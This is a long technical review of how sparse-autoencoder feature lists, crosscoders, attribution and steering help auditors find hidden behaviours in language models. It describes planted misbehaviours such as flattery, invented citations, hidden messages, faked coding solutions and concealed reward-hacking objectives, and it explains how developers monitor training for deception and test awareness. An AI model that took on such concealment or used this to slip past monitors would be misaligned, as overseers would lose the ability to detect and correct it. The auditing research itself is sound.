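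Narrow training also leaves unusually clear marks. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals, without using an SAE. They averaged the change in each model's state over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then looked at which words this average change promoted and what the model wrote when they steered with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the change promoted words such as "Culinary", and steering with it produced recipes.

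An AI agent with these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. But ordinary training to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can do well by representing baking all the time. Results from mixing in unrelated text support this explanation. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, none of the agents could reliably identify even the broad aim. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil, most of all in a small Llama model.

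Misaligned models made by narrow fine-tuning are therefore an easy test for activation differences. Wang and colleagues showed by steering that the features they found affect the model's behaviour, and these traces don't undermine that result. But activation differences may not find the causal features as successfully in a model whose problem arose during months of varied training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise expect them to find even fewer causal features after broader training, though they did not test this.

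Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) ran the closest test in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They looked for features that were more active in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the version before chat training, and found nothing they could interpret. The change between the models may have been too large, but they list other possible reasons, including a weak SAE. They also left out the steering test, which may be essential.

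Paired answers from one model avoid this problem, since nothing about the model differs between them. But the auditor can't collect pairs if the model misbehaves on every attempt at a prompt, or on only one attempt in a million. The subtraction also doesn't remove anything that regularly accompanies the behaviour. For example, if the answers that validate users too readily are also longer and warmer, features that make the model write at length may score highly.

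### Differences that the dictionary creates

An ordinary SAE may lack features for concepts that a model learns only during fine-tuning. A crosscoder should solve this because it is a dictionary trained on two models at once. Each feature has one activation but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the direction for the original model has zero length, the feature appears to be new in the fine-tuned model.

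In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. 3,176 of its features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were in the base model too.

One cause is that the penalty used to keep activations sparse also shortens decoder directions. For example, a concept might contribute 1 unit to the chat model's state and 0.1 to the base model's. If the penalty shortens each contribution by 0.2, stopping at zero, the crosscoder records 0.8 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, even though the base model represents it more weakly. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, because the two together incur the same penalty as a single shared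 feature.

To detect both errors, the researchers checked how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's states. They found the factor $\beta$ by which to scale the feature's contribution so that it best matched those states, then divided $\beta$ by the equivalent factor for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature both models share.

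They also tested whether the features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's state, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most specific to the chat model brought the predictions no closer than those that looked least specific. In a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of features active instead of penalising their size, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%.

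As in the EpiBERT study, ranking features without using the output found ones with large effects, but only when the differences were real. However, the test somewhat favours specific features, because adding a feature already present in the base model's state counts it twice.

Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's states that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured. Dumas and colleagues did better by training an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' states. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

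Crosscoders have a further weakness when fine-tuning is narrow. A small change that greatly affects behaviour may add little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its few active features on things the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards accurate reconstruction of the difference between the models. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, steering with the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. The method did better than earlier methods based on SAEs, but only matched the simpler method of reading the average change in the model's state.

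### When there is no earlier version to compare

Developers usually keep earlier versions of their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that Anthropic compared stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training to see how the model came to recognise when it was being tested. Outside auditors may have only the finished model, and a new release often has a different architecture from the previous one.

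Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore adapted crosscoders to compare unrelated models by reserving some features for each model and sharing the rest. On artificial data with 102 concepts that belonged to only one of two models, this design found more of those concepts than a standard crosscoder. It also generally produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

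Comparing real models revealed a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for American exceptionalism. Steering with the first changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics, and adding the second made Llama assert American superiority. These features can affect what the models write, but two unrelated models differ in their data, design and training, so the comparison can't show which features produced a particular answer.

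## Do top-activation lists help auditors find hidden behaviour?

An auditor who only wants to find out what a model is hiding can use a list of active features for ideas about what to ask next. The model's replies will show whether those ideas were right, so the auditor may not need to know which features produced an answer.

A top-activation list can help an auditor find a hidden behaviour even if the features on it don't cause that behaviour. Suppose a model subtly argues against laws on AI, and a feature for AI policy is near the top of the list. Seeing that feature leads the auditor to ask the model about several laws and notice the bias. The feature may contribute nothing to the bias and fire only because the topic came up.

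If the auditor then reports that the feature causes the bias and recommends suppressing the feature, they are using the list as an explanation. If the feature is active but doesn't cause the bias, suppressing it would leave the bias in place. A wrong explanation is also harder to notice than a wrong lead. An auditor following a wrong lead asks a few questions, sees nothing unusual and moves on, whereas a wrong explanation can go unnoticed until somebody ablates the feature.

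Researchers test whether top-activation lists give auditors useful leads by comparing auditors who have a list with auditors who don't. Nobody ablates the listed features in these comparisons, so even a high success rate would not show that the features cause the behaviour.

### Fifty features at every token

The largest comparison, *AuditBench*, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These behaviours include always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Each behaviour has four versions, which differ in their training and in how hard they are to audit.

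The auditor is an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target model, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checks whether any guess is right. The agent audited every target 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. When it could only chat with the target, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

In one set of runs, the agent also had the SAE tool described earlier, which takes the 50 most active features at each token and filters them. One filter discards every token whose features don't form a coherent group. The tool always uses the same 50 general prompts, and the agent can't run it on a prompt of its own.

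SAEs helped little on any of the four types of target. With 896 runs per set, chance would rarely move the overall success rate by more than about five percentage points, so a large benefit would have shown up. The three best tools, which automatically try many varied prompts on the target, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

The five tools that use the target's internal state, including the SAE, had mixed results. On average, success with these tools rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of target to audit, stayed at about 34% on another type, and fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the remaining two. The gains came mainly from tools other than the SAE.

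Parts of the tool's design may have made it less effective. Several of the planted behaviours appear only in particular situations. For example, one target hides messages in its output only when the context suggests it is producing training data for another model. A feature that fires only in that situation can't appear on a list made from unrelated prompts.

The tool also ranks features by raw activation and doesn't compare the target with the original Llama, so features that fire on these prompts in any version of the model stay on the list unless the filters remove them. The coherence filter could discard a token at which one revealing feature fired among several unrelated ones. The SAE comes from the original model, so it may lack features for whatever the extra training added.

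The result is therefore evidence against this particular tool more than against other uses of activations. The agent is also a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same lists. But *AuditBench* acknowledges that its targets may be easier to audit than real ones, because of the traces of narrow training that Minder and colleagues found.

### When the list points to the right topic

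The list seems to have made a large difference on one target, a model that expresses scepticism about regulating AI when someone brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The list contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until it found that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

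If the list had no effect and the nine successes were spread at random across the 32 runs, the group without the list would get at most one of them about 0.8% of the time. But *AuditBench* picked this target from 56 as an illustration, and one gap of this size among that many could be luck. The agent's questions followed from the features it had seen, which is better evidence that the list helped.

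The features may not have caused the bias, since they were active on general prompts in which the model was not discussing any law. They may reflect the model having learned its behaviour from documents about AI regulation. Some might also fire in the original Llama whenever someone asks it about itself as an AI. In either case, they would explain little about why the model argues as it does, but they gave the agent a good subject to ask about.

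Because the prompts were fixed, the tool gave much the same list in all 16 runs, yet half of those runs failed. Other tools did better on this target. Auditors succeeded in 14 runs with a language model trained to describe internal states in words, and in 15 runs each with two of the tools that try many prompts.

On another target, the list was relevant but didn't help the agents. When this model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that only returns the expected answers to the test cases, and presents this as a complete solution. The list included SAE features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the behaviour because test cases consist of inputs and outputs. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was faking solutions.

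An auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour could form many hypotheses from a feature for the format of programming problems, even though the connection is easy to see in hindsight. The model might write insecure code, favour one programming language or refuse certain problems. The AI-regulation features narrowed the search much further, because the hidden behaviour in that case was an opinion that the model revealed when simply asked about the topic.

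### Why relevant evidence often goes to waste

*AuditBench* calls this problem the tool-to-agent gap, and it also occurs with tools that don't use SAEs. One target model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An automated testing tool gave agents written summaries that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents still mistook it for sycophancy.

According to the online summary of *AuditBench*, an agent that reads a list of features also has to work out which ones are relevant without knowing what it is looking for. Suppose a list suggests 40 themes, one of them is right, and the agent has time to follow up five. If it can't tell the themes apart, it has a 12.5% chance (5/40) of choosing the right one. Following up the list also takes time that the agent could have used to pursue its own ideas.

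This drawback can be large. Agents that read the summaries from the automated tests questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They did better on some behaviours but missed others that agents with no extra tools usually found. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% for agents that only chatted with the target.

The same problem affects how researchers judge a tool. During development, *AuditBench* gave a language model a description of the hidden behaviour and had it decide whether each tool's output was strong evidence of that behaviour. This sensibly separates the quality of the evidence from the difficulty of interpreting it. But a judge that has been told that a model fakes its solutions will notice the programming feature immediately. So when researchers already know the answer and point to a matching feature, this is weak evidence that a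 list would help an auditor who doesn't know it.

### Guessing a secret word

A simpler task shows how often the right feature reaches the top of a list. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each give hints about a secret word but never state it. They asked each model for hints with ten prompts and averaged every feature's activation over each reply. They then used a prepared table to convert the strongest features into words.

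This tests raw activation, without correcting for features that fire on everything. The table compares it with the logit lens, which converts the state at a middle layer directly into scores for possible next tokens, and with a second language model that read the hints.

| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of ten replies | Replies in which it found the word |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest SAE feature | 35% | 12% |
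| Five strongest SAE features | 55% | 35% |
| Top word from the logit lens | 35% | 16.5% |
| Top five words from the logit lens | 75% | 35% |
| Another model reading the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

The right feature was among the top five in 35% of replies and ranked first in 12%. If the order within the top five were random, it would have ranked first in about a fifth of that 35%, or 7% of all replies, so the order was somewhat informative. But in most of the replies where it reached the top five, another feature ranked above it.

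The 55% also allows for many wrong guesses. Five features from each of ten replies can give an auditor up to 50 candidates. That is manageable if each is quick to check, such as a single word, but not if each is a vague theme that takes a whole conversation to investigate.

Reading the model's hints worked much better than reading the SAE features. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model that was hiding an objective wouldn't give hints about it. But the result does mean this task can't show that an SAE finds something an auditor would otherwise miss.

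### What the auditor already knows

Cywiński and colleagues suggested removing features that fire too often. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did something similar with the density-weighted score described earlier. It also added two kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction without revealing its content, and another tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

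In each trial, a small language model acted as the auditor. It read one prompt, one reply and information about the highest-scoring features, then guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, lists from the SAE significantly improved its guesses in most settings, compared with reading the prompt and reply alone.

The study also made the same kind of list from the model before it learned the secret, a control that *AuditBench*'s SAE tool lacks. These lists either didn't improve the auditor's guesses or made them worse, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the lists from the trained model helped because the extra training had changed its internal state in a way that reflected the secret, not just because they gave the auditor more information about the conversation's topic.

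The auditor did better when given the tokens most similar to a feature's vector than when given a written description of the feature. If the secret word were "gold", for instance, the tokens might include "gold" itself, while a description might only mention precious metals. The researchers note that descriptions are broader and that their usefulness depends heavily on their quality. The advantage of tokens may not extend to behaviours that no single word captures, such as deferring to users who are wrong.

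Lists were less useful when the prompt asked for the secret directly. They still helped auditors find the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but hardly helped with the secret word. A model can refuse to answer such a question without using the secret, so the features that represent the secret may never fire. In the same test, the best methods that used only the model's replies succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and the encoded instruction.

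The auditor in this study knew much more than an auditor usually would. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and they chose which tokens to examine with the secret in mind. When the secret was the user's gender, they used the features at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's prompt. By contrast, an *AuditBench* agent didn't know whether it was looking for a political bias, a coding habit or a tone of voice.

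*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) shows how much this knowledge matters. It tests an SAE on the secret words and the user's gender, without letting the auditor see the model's reply. It compares the SAE with a model trained to answer questions about internal states and with a retrieval method that needs no training. The retrieval method searches 26 million stored internal states for those most similar to the one in question, and an AI agent then reads the texts they came from.

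| Method | Secret word | User's gender |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 51% | 72% |
| Retrieval | 73% | 94% |
| Trained model that describes internal states | 80% | 91% |

The scores for words are generous, because a related guess such as "music" for "song" also counted as correct. For gender, the SAE did no better than chance, which is 50%, until Balasubramanian and Feizi removed every feature whose label didn't explicitly concern gender. With this filter, it scored 72%, which looks like a modest success.

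The full list therefore contained useful evidence, but the guesser couldn't pick it out from the other features. An auditor can apply the same filter only if they already suspect that gender is the secret. The list then helps them decide between male and female, but it doesn't help them think of gender in the first place. The retrieval method's higher scores also suggest that the internal state contained more information than the guesser got from the list.

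Secrets may also be unusually easy to detect in these models' internal states. In an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, the researchers trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, which they added for the final version. Without those conversations, training left such strong traces of the secret word that methods based on internal states looked unrealistically effective. The first secret-word study may have had the same problem, in which case its success rates for SAE features are probably too high.

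### An audit with access to the training data

Human auditors have used SAEs with more success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective or where that objective came from. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training. It did whatever it believed these reward models rated highly, even if its own training had never rewarded that behaviour.

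The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective, but the fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The successful teams found the objective by discovering a small part of the training data that described the errors in reward models. One technique was to identify SAE features that were highly active on this data, using the SAE as an index to the training documents. Once a team had found the right documents, it could read about the errors in plain language and check whether the model exploited them, so it didn't have to infer the objective from the features' labels.

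It also didn't matter whether the features caused the model to exploit the errors. The auditor is looking for documents about a topic, so high activation is the right criterion here. A feature that fires only on text about reward models would be ideal, even if it had no effect on the model's behaviour.

We can't tell from the game how much the SAE added, because the successful teams also had the training data and other techniques, including ways of questioning the model. With only four teams, the result could also be a coincidence. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. An outside auditor will rarely have a commercial model's training data, and without it an SAE can't lead them to the revealing document.

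### Facts that models withhold in practice

In all of these studies, researchers planted the behaviours in the models. Casademunt and colleagues instead studied open models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers about politically sensitive topics but sometimes answer correctly. Their test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer could include.

They worried that an SAE might work only as a text search tool. If a feature's label came from passages about a censored event, the label could contain facts from those passages, which the auditor would then attribute to the model. They therefore trained the SAE on general web text and chats, and removed passages containing keywords for the sensitive topics before generating the labels.

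A few of the features still seemed to add information that wasn't in the text. For example, one question was about how practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, organise protests and awareness campaigns abroad. It activated a feature for distributing leaflets, which practitioners often do but the question didn't mention. But most of the active features were closely tied to the tokens that activated them, so the researchers learned nothing from them that they couldn't read in the text.

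Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that SAEs were effective here and left them out of their main comparison, although they don't rule out that SAEs could work on future models. The models did have the knowledge. Asking one of them each question ten times recovered 26% of the facts, and the best of the other methods raised this to 73%.

Feature lists may be particularly poorly suited to this task. Someone who asks about protests abroad already knows the topic, so a feature for protests gives them no new information. They need facts such as who did what and when, and feature labels, such as "distributing leaflets", are rarely that specific. In the *AuditBench* case about AI regulation, by contrast, the agent was missing only the topic and could find out the rest by asking.

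The attempt also says little about ranking by raw activation, because the researchers selected features with the baseline-corrected score described earlier.

### How one developer selects features

Developers audit their own models before releasing them and describe the results in a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes a section on the model's internal activity. Anthropic used SAE features both to find transcripts that deserved attention and to investigate the causes of a behaviour, and it selected the features differently for each purpose.

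To monitor the model during training, an automated system identified features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception and awareness of being tested. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, the system then periodically sampled transcripts and checked the model's internal activity. Because this approach starts with a concept, nobody has to work out what a long list of active features has in common.

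When a deception feature fires on a transcript, a reviewer has a reason to read it. Even a feature that doesn't cause the behaviour is useful for this, as long as it fires in the right places. A story about a liar might also activate the feature, but the reviewer would notice that within seconds. The main limitation is that this kind of monitoring can only find problems somebody thought to look for, while a top-activation list could in principle reveal something unexpected.

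Anthropic uses a different selection method to study what drives a behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, describes using gradient attribution to identify causally important features. Its examples include features labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The card's analysis of overly aggressive actions also covers the internal representations that mediate destructive actions.

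Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on activation strength alone to explain what the model did. Neither does OpenAI, whose two-step method for emergent misalignment includes steering with each feature on the shortlist.

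## Are attribution and intervention a sound standard to judge the lists by?

Most of the evidence against top-activation lists comes from comparing them with attribution, ablation or steering. If those measures are unreliable, some of the features that seem to have no effect on the behaviour may in fact cause it. Each measure has a known weakness. Attribution is an estimate that can fail for large changes, and ablation can miss a cause if another part of the model compensates for its removal. Steering measures what a feature can do when its activation is artificially changed, which may differ from what it did in a given reply.

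### How far the estimate holds

Attribution assumes that the slope of the score stays constant throughout the edit. In the steering tests described earlier, this worked fairly well up to a feature's maximum activation but often failed at five times that distance. How often it fails there depends on the features tested. Guo and colleagues found that the estimate was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the features FDFI selected, but for 39% to 60% of those with the largest probe weights.

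Steps this large take the model far from its normal behaviour. With the FDFI features, they changed the model's top answer in 30% to 68% of trials, compared with 5% to 22% for steps of one maximum activation.

Ablating many features at once can also change the model's state a lot. When Guo and colleagues scaled down these joint ablations, the error in the gradient's prediction shrank roughly with the square of the edit's size on all four models, as expected for a smooth function. This suggests a check that takes little compute, which is to compare the effect of removing half of each activation with the effect of removing all of it. If the first is about half the second, the slope is probably fairly constant and the attribution close to correct.

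Sarkar and Deka give a more worrying result. Their attribution scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the effect of swapping in activations from another input, but only 0.36 with the effect of zero-ablation and 0.19 with that of mean-ablation. The 0.19 could be due to chance. The 0.84 comes from 1,000 randomly chosen features and rises above 0.95 among the top 5%. But the p-value they give for the 0.36 (p = 0.01) would fit a sample of about 50 features, so both lower figures are imprecise.

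Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different interventions. Sarkar and Deka use the gradient of a measure of how much the model's output differs between an original run and a swapped run, so their score comes closest to estimating the effect of swapping. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of the exact ablation they then carried out, on the same prompt, and got higher correlations. An attribution score is therefore a fair standard only for the edit and the output it was computed for.

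How well attribution works also depends on the prompts. Sarkar and Deka checked their scores against 56 features that Marks and colleagues had found a small model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. On prompts that test agreement, the top 5% of features by attribution included 55 of the 56. That result is partly circular, because Marks and colleagues had used attribution to find the 56. On general text, attribution recovered only about 4% of them, which is a clear reason not to compute attributions on text that doesn't show the behaviour.

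### Two ways to improve the estimate

Suppose a score rises by one for each unit of a feature's activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. If the activation is 10, ablating the feature lowers the score by 2. But the slope at 10 is zero, so the attribution is zero too.

Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero to the present activation:

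$$\text{IG}_i = f_i \int_0^1 g(x_t) \cdot d_i \; dt, \qquad x_t = x - (1-t)\, f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x_t$ is the state with a fraction $t$ of the feature's activation left. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.2. Multiplying by the activation of 10 gives 2, which is the right answer.

Computing a separate path for every feature would take longer than ablating each feature in turn. Moving all the features together from zero to their present values takes only about ten backward passes. The scores then add up to the effect of removing every feature at once, but a single feature's score may differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

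Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It starts with the output score and works back through the model, dividing the score at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Where the model applies a curved function, the method can use the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. In the example, that ratio is 2/10, and multiplying it by the input of 10 gives 2 again.

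The result depends on the rules one picks for dividing the score, and attention is a difficult case. A common simplification treats the attention weights between tokens as fixed. This would miss features that act by changing where the model attends, and the ablations of attention features described earlier showed that such features exist.

### When other parts make up for an ablation

Suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and a model's refusal score is the sum of the two activations, capped at 1. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Gradient attribution gives the same wrong answer, because the slope is zero when the sum is 2. Removing both features lowers the score to 0, which shows that at least one of them is needed. Integrated gradients would assign 0.5 to each feature if both activations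 were raised from 0 together.

In this example, both features were already doing the job. Other parts of a model can also change what they do after an ablation and compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. One simple cause is that language models rescale their internal state before many computations. If a state of (3, 4) is rescaled to length one, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1), so the second number has a larger effect than before.

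One can measure compensation by repeating the ablation while holding the later layers at their original activity. If the score falls by 2 with those layers fixed but by only 0.5 when they can change, they compensated for the other 1.5.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports what looks like strong evidence of redundancy. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". On average, it scored the right name about 3.7 higher than the wrong one. Munigety trained an SAE on such sentences and found features that fire when a particular name is the right answer. Ablating one of these features reduced the gap for its name by 0.67 on average. When 15 of them were ablated together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts.

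However, the sentences used 16 names, and ablating a feature had almost no effect on names other than its own. On any one prompt, probably only one or two of the 15 removed features mattered. Accuracy also doesn't change if the right name's lead shrinks but doesn't disappear. The experiment shows that the model can do without these features, but testing whether they back each other up would require removing several features for the same name. The three Qwen features that garbled recipes only when suppressed together are a clearer case of a joint effect.

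Because of redundancy, ablating a feature alone can't rule out that it contributes to the behaviour, but this doesn't show that activation strength is a good way to rank features. When Shu and colleagues removed features in groups, removing the most active ones still did much less damage than removing those with the highest attribution. Backup features, which can take over when others are removed, could explain some of this difference, because attribution tends to favour features without backups. Testing this would require removing larger groups of related active features and checking whether the behaviour suddenly fails.

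### What a feature can do when pushed

Steering has a different problem, because adding a feature can change a model's behaviour even if that feature was inactive on similar prompts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, added features to a model's state while it answered harmful requests, and recorded the smallest amount that raised the share of refusals by ten percentage points. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features could do this, but 59 of the 75 never fired on 99 reference prompts of the same kind. At least 57 features could therefore raise refusals despite being inactive on those prompts.

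The study's main finding is that a feature's decoder direction partly predicts how much steering the feature needs. Khan and colleagues measured how crowded each direction is by its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Features with more crowded directions needed less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and of −0.19 and −0.22 at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relationship disappeared near the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, and on Qwen3-8B it was absent among the features that could reach the threshold. Even where the relationship held, crowding helped to rank features by how much steering they needed but hardly predicted the actual amount.

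The geometry may explain this. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding an amount $\alpha$ of one also moves the state by $\alpha c$ along the other. Steering a feature with many close neighbours therefore steers them too, and if they also promote refusal, the effect measured for that feature includes theirs. The neighbours of easily steered features were indeed 3.4 times as closely aligned with a "refusal direction". But Khan and colleagues defined that direction as the average of the features they selected, so any feature close to many others in the set is likely to align with it to some extent.

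Crowding may also make steering less precise. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the output from one text to another, and how many features in a later layer moved for a given change in output. In GPT-2 small, steering more crowded features tended to move more later-layer features for the same change in output (rank correlation 0.47).

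In all four models, properties computable without steering, such as crowding and how strongly the decoder direction affects the scores of possible next tokens, predicted these side effects better than activation strength did. But the best single predictor varied by model. When Duan used the predictions to choose features for new texts, the chosen features were both more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2 small, but only one of these measures clearly improved in each of the other three models.

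### Why steering needs random directions

All 300 of the features that Khan and colleagues tested on Llama could raise refusals by ten points, so the choice of feature may not have mattered much. For their two controls, they shuffled the data or left out a predictor, but they did not steer along a random direction. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, a random direction raised the share of attacks resisted by about 12 percentage points, which would have been enough to count it as a steerable refusal feature under the ten-point standard.

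Moving a model's state a long way in any direction can change its answers. Steering the same distance in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from distance alone, but it doesn't control for the effect of also moving the model along neighbouring features, which point in similar directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every feature, so steering along it barely changes any of them. An auditor also needs to steer with features that have just as many close neighbours but are unrelated to the behaviour.

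### A toy study in which features seemed to do nothing

Sometimes the intervention is sound but the researcher applies it to the wrong feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 inputs into a state of eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. The true direction of each input is known, so Bal matched each input to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, ablated that feature, and checked whether the input disappeared from the model's output.

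In a deliberately poor SAE, ablation had no effect for 17 of the 22 inputs, because the matched features never fired when those inputs were present. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a standard test of a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, were inert. But 77% is 17 out of 22, which is the share of all the matches, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as passing the test.

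Bal later retrained this SAE and a good one with a fully reproducible procedure and repeated the audit. This time, 3 of 18 good matches were inert in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 in the good one.

All five had the same cause. The toy model stores some pairs of inputs in opposite directions, and the SAE learns only one feature for each of these pairs, which fires for one input and never for the other. The matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted this feature as a nearly perfect match for both. Ablation correctly showed that the feature contributed nothing when the second input was present.

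The direction itself still affects the model's output. Pushing these features backwards moved the second input's output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average other output. An early version of Bal's code always pushed forwards, which could drive an output below zero. The toy model sets negative outputs to zero, so the feature then seemed to have no effect in this test either.

An auditor of a real model can avoid both mistakes by checking that a feature fired before interpreting its ablation, and by steering in both directions. It is harder to say how often the problem arises in practice. When Bal tried 83 concepts on GPT-2 small, only seven had a match, even under a looser standard, and one of those matches never fired.

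### If the dictionary lacks the mechanism

Every ranking has a top entry, even if the SAE has no feature for what caused the behaviour. Attribution may then favour whichever features overlap most with the missing direction. An auditor can get some idea of how much is missing by including the SAE's error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, in the calculation:

$$g \cdot x = g \cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(g \cdot d_i) + g \cdot \varepsilon$$

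The last term is the attribution of the SAE's reconstruction error, and computing it takes only one more dot product. If it is large compared with the features' total, the list leaves out much of the explanation. A small value doesn't show that the list is complete, because missing mechanisms with opposite effects could cancel out.

Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to their counts to estimate how complete current dictionaries are. They infer that the widest SAE had found about 72% of the high-attribution features that wider ones would eventually find. That SAE had found 1,427, but the 95% interval for the eventual total runs from 545 to 5,130, so the data are too uncertain to show how complete the dictionaries are.

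They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known causal directions. None of the SAEs recovered any of them, even though a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.3. In the 64 dimensions they used, a random direction has nearly a 1% chance of matching each of the 50, so even a small dictionary should have matched a few by chance. The result probably reflects a fault in the experiment more than a weakness in SAEs.

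Reading the model's neurons directly would avoid relying on a learned dictionary, but an auditor would still have to find out which active neurons matter.

### A procedure for auditors

Researchers can manage these weaknesses by using the measures together. Activation and attribution take little enough compute to screen thousands of features, and interventions can then test the few that remain. Munigety proposes a similar sequence that begins with writing down what would count as success. Each step below has some support from the experiments, although no study ran all of them in this order.

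Before starting, the auditor chooses an output score, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of a neutral one, and sets some prompts aside for the last step.

1. Filter by activity. Keep the features that fired before the behaviour appeared, at any token and not just the last. Make a separate list of features that were less active than usual, because a behaviour can also result from a feature that failed to fire.

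2. Correct for a baseline. Compare the activations with those on texts that match in topic and format but lack the behaviour. Use the comparison to mark what is unusual, and don't discard the common features yet, since a feature that is always on could still be the cause.

3. Rank by attribution. Multiply activation by slope on each prompt before averaging, and include the SAE's error term. If the model sometimes gives a good answer to the same prompt, rank by the attribution difference. For the leading features, average the slope over several points. How selectively a feature fires is no substitute for this step. Among ten of Munigety's name features, the two most selective had the smallest effects when ablated.

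4. Intervene with controls. Ablate the leading features one at a time and then in related groups, in case they back each other up. Ablate equally active features from further down the ranking for comparison. When steering, use amounts close to the feature's natural activation, try both directions, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length. Read the replies too, because automatic checks can miss text that has broken down.

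5. Confirm on held-out prompts, including some with different wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences about giving, the name features still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. An auditor who checked only that the feature still fired would have missed that it had almost stopped mattering.
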